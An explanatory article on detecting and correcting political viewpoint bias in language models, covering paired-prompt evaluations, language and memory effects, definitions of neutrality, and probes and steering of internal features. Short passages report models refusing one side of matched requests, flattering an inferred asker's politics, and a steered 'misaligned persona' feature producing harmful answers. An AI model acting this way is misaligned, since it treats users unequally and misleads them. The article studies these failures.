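# Using interpretability to find and correct systematic viewpoint bias in a deployed language model

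## What viewpoint bias is and how a model's internals are read

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, which of two countries is to blame for a conflict, or what is wrong with a religion. A model has viewpoint bias if it consistently favours one side of such questions in the content, effort or tone of its answers, or in whether it helps at all. Developers can respond by rewriting the model's instructions or training it further. They can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, search for the pattern behind the bias, and act on that pattern. Interpretability is the study of these internal computations.

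### A pair of opposing requests

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of viewpoint bias in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to criticise Christianity and to criticise Islam. For Christianity, it listed ten criticisms under separate headings, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism, most of them aimed at Christian teaching and institutions as such. For Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack" on any religion, then gave a shorter list aimed at governments, extremist movements and patriarchal readings of scripture, and offered a stronger critique if the user wanted one. Someone who saw only one of these answers would probably find it defensible.

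One lopsided pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Bias is a pattern over many pairs, and Phan and colleagues found similar asymmetries across dozens of topics, including gun control and immigration. An even-handed model, by contrast, gives equally good and equally engaged answers to matching requests from opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the example of a model that fails this standard by writing three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other.

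Definitions of bias differ on whether a model that states political opinions is biased. Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistent treatment, so someone who dislikes all animals equally has no bias against cats. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias, one of which is the model presenting political opinions as its own. Anthropic acknowledges that no agreed definition exists. Defining bias by treatment is practical because a tester can compare two answers without first settling who is right about abortion. But the comparison is fair only if the two requests are well matched. And where the evidence strongly supports one side, two equally confident answers would be a fault.

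Social bias, which is separate from viewpoint bias, is stereotyped or unequal treatment of groups defined by traits such as age, disability or gender. Researchers measure the two with different tests, and a model could do well on the tests for social bias and badly on those for viewpoint bias. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, measured social biases with a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes, and measured political stances with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

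Viewpoint bias is different from factual error. An answer can slant through emphasis and selection "even when individual facts are correct", as OpenAI puts it. A wrong date is a mistake, and becomes evidence of bias only if such mistakes keep helping the same side. One-sidedness that the user asked for is not bias either. A model should write a persuasive essay against gun control when asked, and the test for bias is whether it writes an equally good essay for the opposite side on request.

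Most of the research concerns partisan viewpoints in the United States, but the bias can also be between religions, as above, or countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of conflict scenarios that were identical except that the countries were swapped. In 22.3% of pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries. The highest rate outside the Qwen3.5 family was 2.8%.

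A model may also favour the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more gently than other companies', but Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The result depends on the task, though. In a narrower test in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that tagged one AI company, then estimated the chance that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the tag was Anthropic, GPT-5.5's showed no shift for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google.

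### What deployment adds to the trained model

Training produces a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. A deployed model is that file plus the product around it. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that much confusion comes from treating the two as the same thing. Any of several parts of a deployed model can produce a slanted answer.

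Some of the slant may come from post-training. A model that has only learned to predict text is a base model, and it will continue a partisan sentence in a partisan voice. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers. Lin stresses that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a removable filter over a neutral core. Developers also use post-training to try to reduce bias. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude for answers that fit written traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal.

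The model then receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Anthropic uses one on its own site to ask for balance on political topics, and reports that it can make "a substantial difference". Businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface don't have to follow the same standard and can have the model reflect their own perspective. So a model with the same weights could be even-handed in one product and openly partisan in another.

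Filters sit outside the model and block or replace text entering or leaving it. *R1dacted* (2025) found that QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, censored very little when the researchers ran it on their own machines and much more on its official website. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on the sovereignty of Taiwan, some questions to Qwen3 Max returned server errors, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. Censorship can also be built into a model's weights. DeepSeek's R1, for example, passes its censorship on to models that other developers train on its outputs.

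Finally, many assistants store notes about the user. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts a set of Republican or Democratic opinions on four issues, then opened new chats and asked about other subjects. Answers to the "Republican" accounts focused more on the economy and local matters, while answers to the "Democratic" accounts focused more on democracy and global concerns. This was a small qualitative study of GPT-4o, now an old model, but *PersistBench* (2026) treats the effect as a general failure mode in which stored beliefs sway answers that ought to be neutral. Even without stored notes, a cue in the conversation may be enough to change the answers. Across the six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), those that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right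 when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican.

The source of a slant determines whether interpretability can find it. A system prompt and stored memories reach the model as text and affect its internal numbers, but an investigator will see the effect only by running the model with the same text. An external filter does not change the model's internals, so interpretability cannot detect it. Reading a model's internals also requires its weights, which most leading developers keep private. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compared the behaviour of six leading models but could examine the internals of only one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, because no other had public weights that matched the version tested.

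### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The values it computes for a particular text are its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that much of the political research uses, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Below, h denotes this list for one token at one layer.

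A single entry of h rarely means anything by itself, so researchers work with directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries along which some property of the text varies. If d is a direction of length 1, the projection h·d, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far the activation lies along d.

The simplest way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes a probe that predicts political party, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, each labeled with its author's party. The weights it learned at layer 18 of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B form a partisan direction. The probe classifies tweets with a positive projection onto this direction as Republican and those with a negative projection as Democratic. Given one tweet from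 each party, it scores the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. This shows that information about party is present at layer 18, but not that the model uses it when writing an answer.

A probe finds only what its labels ask for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

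h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, zᵢ is how strongly it is active on this token, and b is a constant offset. Researchers call each dictionary direction a feature. The SAE is trained to balance reconstructing h accurately against using very few non-zero strengths. Researchers expect this to work because of the superposition hypothesis, under which models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others.

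Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method works on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. However, their SAEs left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a viewpoint signal in that portion could go undetected.

With a direction in hand, an investigator can change the activations while the model runs and watch what happens to the answers. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, with α setting the strength and the sign, a rule that *VIAS* (2026) states in the same form:

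h → h + αd

Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction:

h → h − (h·d)d

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, with h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The length of d is 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of h onto d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Ablation subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. Steering with α = −1 subtracts d and leaves (1.4, 0.2), whose projection is 1.0. If d stood for a partisan lean, ablation would remove the lean and steering would halve it.

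The two operations can give different results on another token. Take h = (0, 1), which has a projection of 0.8. Ablation again brings the projection to zero, but steering with α = −1 gives (−0.6, 0.2) and a projection of −0.2. The same correction that halved a strong lean therefore pushes a weak one past zero. Zero also may not be the politically neutral point on this scale.

Switching off an SAE feature is a third operation, because dictionary directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary contains d = (0.6, 0.8) and e = (1, 0), with no offset. The activation (2, 1) is then exactly 1.25d + 1.25e. Setting the strength of d to zero leaves (1.25, 0), which still has a projection of 0.75 on d, all of it from e. Full ablation would remove that 0.75 as well, disturbing the part of the activation that belongs to e. Anthropic notes that zeroing one direction in a real dictionary also affects several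 correlated features. This is one way a change aimed at a model's answers about abortion might also affect its answers about immigration.

### How features get their labels

An SAE's features come without names. People name a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they share. Tam did this by hand, reading the thirty tweets that most activated each candidate. When there are millions of features, language models do the work. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give one model 40 short passages that activate a feature and have it write a description. Another model then uses the description to predict which further passages will activate the feature, and the description is scored by the accuracy of those predictions. By the paper's estimate, describing a million features costs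 $200.

A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the feature's effect on the model's output can be very different from what the description suggests. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a feature that is active on text about business competition but promotes the concept of war (as in "trade war" or "bidding war") when they amplify it. Similarly, a feature labeled "opposition to abortion" could be active whenever a text mentions such opposition, even in a balanced summary, and have no part in making an answer one-sided.

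*Circuits Updates* (May 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes two features in one of the company's models that were both active on the word "green", in similar passages, and both raised the probability of green-related words. When the researchers suppressed one, the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged but changed the model's numerical colour code for green to the code for blue. The team then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each of ten groups of similar features by how likely they were to change a given answer. When Claude was given only the passages that activated each feature, the right feature's average rank was 0.457, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Information about the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into improved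 this to 0.355. These results are preliminary and based on few examples, but they suggest that a label alone is nearly useless for identifying which feature affects a given answer.

A feature's label is a hypothesis, which researchers test by steering or ablation. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI named one feature of GPT-4o "misaligned persona" after finding that quotations from morally dubious characters activated it most. The researchers then added the feature's direction to a normal model, which began giving harmful answers, and subtracted it from misbehaving models, which improved.

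Because of these difficulties, correcting viewpoint bias through a model's internals has to follow a particular order. The developer first has to show, with many opposing pairs, that the deployed system favours one side, and then find features whose activity correlates with the slant. Steering and ablating those features can show which of them cause it. Comparing the model before and after each stage of training can show which stage introduced the slant, and so whether new training data or a different reward might remove it. The developer then corrects the slant by steering the model as it runs, editing its weights or retraining it, and tests the model again on the original pairs and on everything else it is supposed to do.

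## Showing that a deployed model favours one side

Complaints about a model's politics are usually too broad to investigate. "Chinese models are pro-China", for example, doesn't specify the models, the questions or the language. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, turned this complaint into a test for the evaluation company Vals AI, putting hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. Some questions were factual, some asked for an opinion and some were about what ought to happen. Ozerov also varied the language, the information the model had about its user and the required form of the answer. Some Chinese models criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and wrote that UN bodies, journalists and academics had documented the violations extensively.

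Ozerov scored an answer as having a "pro-China lean" if it agreed with official positions, described the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or sided with government authority on a question of values. One objection to this definition is that official positions are sometimes true, and a model that repeats a true one would still count as leaning.

To be precise enough to investigate, a finding of bias needs to specify the model and its settings, the topic, the direction of the slant, the kind of request and the language. Precision matters more here than in an ordinary audit because the next step is to compare the model's activations on requests that it treats differently. If the finding combines several slants with different causes, the comparison won't distinguish between them.

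A model's political bias can depend on the topic. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a study in which researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues before Sweden's 2026 election. They classed each of the roughly 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the parties' campaign positions. The models favoured no single party and mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. Summarising this as "Grok is biased" would lead an investigator to look for a general partisan feature, although the evidence points to those three topics.

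### Paired prompts

Anthropic's paired-prompts test is the most widely used way to check a complaint that a deployed model favours one side. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from current US politics. Both prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing perspectives, for example one about Democratic healthcare policies and the other about Republican ones. The nine task types include persuasive essays, funny stories, questions about what research supports a position, and direct requests for the model's opinion. Some pairs argue for and against a position, while others imitate how users with different politics would ask for help.

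A second model, the grader, reads the answers and scores three things:

- Even-handedness: whether both requests got helpful answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats, counterarguments or expressions of uncertainty.
- Refusals: whether the model declined to help.

A model can do well on one measure of viewpoint bias and badly on another. In Anthropic's first published results, from November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness, meaning that it mostly argued each side equally well when asked, but it acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers.

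The headline even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. Suppose two models each fail 5% of pairs. One gives conservatives the worse answer in every failed pair, and the other splits its failures evenly between the two sides. They get the same score, but only the first has a viewpoint bias. An investigator therefore has to go back to the failed pairs and count how often each side got the worse answer.

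The grader is another source of doubt. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 about the even-handedness of 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 about 94%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

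The graders' disagreements are more informative. In a sample of 250 prompts, Anthropic found the biggest gap between the graders on answers from Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but said only that the issue was complex and that people see it differently, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both sides got help but one got a clearer and better-supported argument. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade. A small part of the disagreement may be technical, since Anthropic could read Claude's grades from its token probabilities but had only GPT-5's written verdicts. Most of it seems to be about what even-handedness means. Claude's stricter reading is probably better for finding viewpoint bias, because a large share of complaints are about polite non-answers to one side.

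The November 2025 comparison covered six models that newer ones have since replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

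The September 2026 figures are higher and more useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 94.9%. On 1,350 pairs, that is a fall from roughly 69 uneven pairs to roughly 23. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. An investigator can use this detail to decide where in Mythos 5 to look. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

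In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the score, and ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. A judge model from another company passed Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 34 to 36 of the pairs, but 36 pairs are too few to tell 99% from 95%. In repeated runs, the site found stronger evidence of lopsided answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested.

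Claude's scores are so close to 100% that the test can detect little further bias. Claude may have little bias left, but the prompts have been public since 2025, the grader is a Claude model, and each test is one short request with no conversation before it. Any remaining bias is more likely to appear in conditions the test doesn't cover.

### Grading one answer at a time

OpenAI's October 2025 test rates each answer separately. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

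GPT-5 grades each answer on five axes:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: adopting the user's slant and amplifying it.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for a one-sided answer.
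- Political refusals: declining to answer without a good reason.

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The rubric is so strict that even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity score above zero.

These models are all old now, but their results are still a good example of a usable finding. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions pulled them further from objectivity than charged conservative questions did. Biased answers usually stated opinions, covered only one side or amplified the user's slant. The test therefore shows the direction of the bias and the kind of question that triggers it, which a single even-handedness percentage would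 not.

The direction of the bias is less certain than the condition under which it appears, because OpenAI's liberal and conservative questions are not matched. The mildly liberal question on immigration asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. These call for different answers, so part of the gap between results on liberal and conservative questions could come from the questions themselves. Anthropic's matched pairs have less of this problem.

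OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the rate among political answers must be higher, possibly much higher.

### Quizzes and open requests

Much of the evidence that language models lean left comes from political quizzes. In a quiz such as the Political Compass, the model agrees or disagrees with fixed statements, and the quiz converts its answers into a position on a political map. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) reports that most models come out as left-libertarian on these quizzes, whichever company made them.

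Tam argues that the quiz itself may create this lean. A statement like "The government should regulate corporations more" leaves no room for an answer that gives both sides. The model must commit itself, and its default choices may happen to match positions that the quiz codes as progressive. Tam gave the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to continue, and it produced balanced text every time. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" by calling the topic complex and sensitive, then set out arguments for and against. It continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" by identifying the foundation as a conservative think tank and listing its positions. (The base model often took a side.)

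Tam's experiment is good evidence that open prompts and quizzes can give different results, but weaker evidence that the quiz creates the lean. It does not include a quiz, so it doesn't show one model leaning left in one format and balanced in the other. The format explains why the model takes a position at all, but not why that position is so often on the left. On a well-balanced quiz, a model with no lean should pick each side about equally often. Tam attributes the direction to an interaction between training and the wording of each question, which means that something in the model helps determine which side it picks.

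A model can also serve both sides well and still favour one when it has to choose. Deployed models often have to choose. They rank search results, flag posts for moderators and pick which three arguments go into a summary, and they can't complete these tasks by saying that both sides have good points. So a quiz probably measures something real but distinct from even-handedness, and a good score on one should not be taken as evidence of a good score on the other.

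A feature that shifts a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might have no effect on its essays. Anthropic's feature-steering study used multiple-choice questions, so its political results mainly apply to forced choices.

Quiz results also depend on the language. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports average scores on 62 political statements, with negative scores indicating a left lean. English scored −1.10, with a 95% interval that barely excludes zero (−2.07 to −0.04). Portuguese was much further left, at −2.49. Spanish and French were close to zero, and Amharic and Northern Sotho leaned right, at about +1.2. Claims that models lean left may therefore apply mostly to English and a few other languages.

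### The language of the request

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured how language affects open-ended writing. They tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages and on 14 topics, which gives 2,464 combinations. In each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of something (such as environmental policies), ten against it and ten with a neutral instruction. Separate embedding models then turned each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each combination, a simple classifier learned to tell the favourable passages from the unfavourable ones, and placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two. The average position of the neutral passages is the model's "neutral point".

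Both ends of the scale come from the same model writing in the same language, so the researchers did not need to define left and right for 16 languages. The classifier uses only finished text, so it works on closed models as well as open ones.

Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point and the choice of model for 12%. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total, so language explains about 7.4% of all the variation and the model about 1.4%. The other 88% of the total was between prompts given to the same model in the same language. It was just as large when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' sampling, so it came from differences in wording. Asking in Thai instead of English matters more than switching from one company's model to another's. Rephrasing the question matters far more than either, so a finding that rests on a single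 wording is very weak evidence.

Almost all of the language effect was specific to particular topics. No language shifted the models in the same direction on every topic, so a developer could not correct the effect with one offset per language. The pattern was also similar across developers, with the average of ten models predicting the eleventh at a correlation of 0.61. This suggests a common cause, perhaps overlapping training data, which the researchers could not access. The test itself is another possible cause, since every model received the same translated phrases. Replacing one phrase with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Translation quirks could therefore explain a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

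Amayuelas and colleagues also had a judge model grade 12,318 pairs of favourable and unfavourable passages for even-handedness, as in Anthropic's test. The judge rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the least even-handed topics for every model, with only 60% to 75% of pairs rated even-handed, compared with more than 82% for each of the other eleven topics. In uneven pairs, the favourable passage was the better one 11.5 times as often as the unfavourable one.

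On those three topics, the side in favour supported gender policies, migration and environmental policies, roughly the progressive side in US terms. A general tendency for models to argue better for things than against them would not explain why these topics did so much worse than "defense operations" or "security measures", where the side in favour is closer to the conservative one. The size of the problem is less certain than its direction, because judges from three developers put the share of even-handed pairs anywhere from 85.9% to 97.2% but agreed on the worst topics and on which side did better.

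Other work finds that language matters less. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language changes the size of a bias but not its direction. It measured attitudes to named politicians, countries and companies instead of positions on issues, which may explain the difference. In the September 2026 audits of Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, none of seven models gave meaningfully different answers in different languages to two questions about US elections. The audits did find some clear differences on European politics. Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian in Ukrainian and rejected the label in French, although it acknowledged the party's ties to Russia in both languages. At least part of this disagreement was over what "pro-Russian" means, since the French answers used a narrower sense of the term.

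### The same question from different users

An audit that sends questions through an API will miss any effect of what the product has stored about its users. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an attempt to measure that effect on real accounts. In the four days before the US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's account. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most.

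ChatGPT answered each question four times, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. It rarely gives the same answer twice, so the difference between the two answers without memory shows how much variation to expect by chance. Only a larger difference counts as an effect of memory. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without any indication of which answers had drawn on memory.

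Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory differed from each other. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

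These effects are small, and the analysis is preliminary. The comparison may also understate the effect of personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Still, the study shows a kind of slant that a test pooling all users could miss. If Democrats get slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones, the two shifts roughly cancel out. An investigator would need to record the user's politics as part of the finding, and would probably look for a feature that represents the user rather than a party.

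### What counts as neutral

Each of these tests assumes a definition of neutrality. Anthropic defines it as even-handedness and also requires that the model be able to describe each side in words that side would accept. One of OpenAI's central requirements is that a slanted question may change an answer's tone but not its reasoning, coverage or facts. Amayuelas and colleagues measure consistency relative to the model's own two extremes. These standards can give different results. For example, a model that gave every user the same mildly progressive answer would be perfectly stable but would still treat conservatives worse.

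Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes that the people on each side judge whether an answer is neutral. Under his standard of "maximum equal approval", an answer on a controversial topic is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side says so. People can say this without agreeing with the answer.

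Suppose a survey finds that 85% of gun-control supporters and 40% of opponents approve of one answer about gun control, 65% of both groups approve of a second, and 30% of both approve of a third. The second is the best by this definition, because the first favours one side and the third has equal but low approval. A fourth answer with 90% and 70% approval is harder to judge. Both sides like it better than the second, but it breaks the rule of equal percentages. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which might favour the fourth answer, so the definition doesn't clearly settle such cases. Applying it also requires surveys, which are far slower than an automated grader, and someone has to decide who the sides are, which is harder in Sweden's multi-party system than in the United States.

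Stray rejects two simpler definitions. The first is that a neutral model should never change anyone's political views. In an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in early 2024, conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Training a model until this effect disappeared would penalise every change of mind, including changes that come from good arguments, so the model might learn to hide information or lie to keep people's views where they were. Stray therefore judges the shift towards Biden by how the models produced it, and does not treat it as proof of bias by itself. The second definition is that a neutral model only has to be accurate, which Stray rejects because a selection of true facts can mislead.

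The most serious objection to balance is that it can conflict with accuracy. When the evidence strongly favours one side, a test that rewards equally strong cases for both will make a model worse. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid this by limiting when they require balance. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which questions are open, and a bias in that decision would not show up in the scores.

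Investigators can partly address this problem by separating facts from values before testing. Whether human activity is warming the climate is a factual question, and the model should answer it the same way for everyone. Whether a carbon tax is worth its cost also depends on how people weigh jobs, prices and future harm, so both sides can fairly expect equal effort from the model. Policy Genome's audits make a similar separation, checking first whether an answer matches the facts and then whether it changes with the language. A model can pass the second check and fail the first by giving the same wrong answer in every language. Many real requests mix facts and values, though. When a model writes a weaker essay against climate policy than for it, a grader can't easily tell whether the model put in less effort or had less evidence to work with. For such pairs of requests, the investigator has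 to read the answers.

In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. When Anthropic published its paired-prompts test that November, Fortune (2025) presented it as a response to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Paired prompts can show that a model favours one side, but they can't show whether its developer intended this.

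## Finding the features that carry political viewpoint

Once a developer has shown that a model favours one side, the next step is to find something inside the model that varies with the slant. With labelled examples, such as texts by Democrats and Republicans, the developer can find a direction in the model's activations by training a probe or by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. Without labels, the developer searches existing units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder or the model's own neurons, for political ones.

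Labels make the search quick and allow its results to be scored, but a probe will use any difference between the two groups, political or not. A search without labels can find features that nobody thought to label, but it relies on feature descriptions that are often wrong, and the slant may not correspond to any single unit.

Most published searches for these features label text by the politics of its author. The features they find are only candidates for explaining a model's bias, because even an unbiased model has to recognise that a sentence sounds Republican to do ordinary tasks like summarising a speech.

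### Probes trained on lawmakers

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) ran one of the earliest searches of this kind in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, using versions with about 7 billion parameters each. They wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the US Congress of 2019 to 2021 and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the model's activations at the end of those words, before it had written anything.

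The label for each politician was a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. It runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe on every attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 2 has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. If x is a head's output and y is the politician's score, the probe is the list of weights θ that minimises

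Σ(y − θ·x)² + λ|θ|²

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual politicians. The researchers trained each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

In each model, the order predicted from the best head had a correlation of about 0.85 with the true order of the unseen politicians. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlation slightly. Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, which suggests that these heads encode ideology mostly linearly.

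Much of that 0.85 correlation probably comes from party alone. A probe that detected only party, and ordered politicians at random within each party, would still reach 0.75 if the two parties were equally large and their scores didn't overlap. Under the same assumptions, reaching 0.85 takes a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. So the probes clearly detect which side a politician is on, but they are much less precise about how far to that side the politician is.

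A bigger weakness is that the prompts contain little except a name, so the probes might be detecting information the model has stored about well-known people. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles. The correlation was 0.80 for Llama 2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna, so the probes had learned more than a list of politicians. But the models' training data also contains a great deal about the reputation of Fox News, so the direction could represent a reputation for being on the right instead of conservative content.

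The researchers also ran the probes on essays the models wrote about policy issues, scoring each token. Passages on the benefits of immigration scored as liberal and passages on its problems as conservative. This is better evidence that the probes respond to content, though the examples were selected.

Adding the probe directions to the heads during generation shifted the models' text in the expected direction on all nine issues tested, most reliably on immigration and abortion. The correlation between steering strength and the rated slant of the text was 0.61 for Llama 2 and a little under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering the early and middle layers worked, but steering from the middle to the last layers had almost no effect. Vicuna's most predictive head is in one of these later layers (24 of 32), so a head may predict ideology very well and still have little influence on what the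 model writes.

### A partisan direction from tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used politicians' own words instead of their names, with the same congressional tweets and Llama 3.1 8B model as *The Neutral Mask*. Tam recorded the residual stream at the last token of each tweet and trained a probe at every layer.

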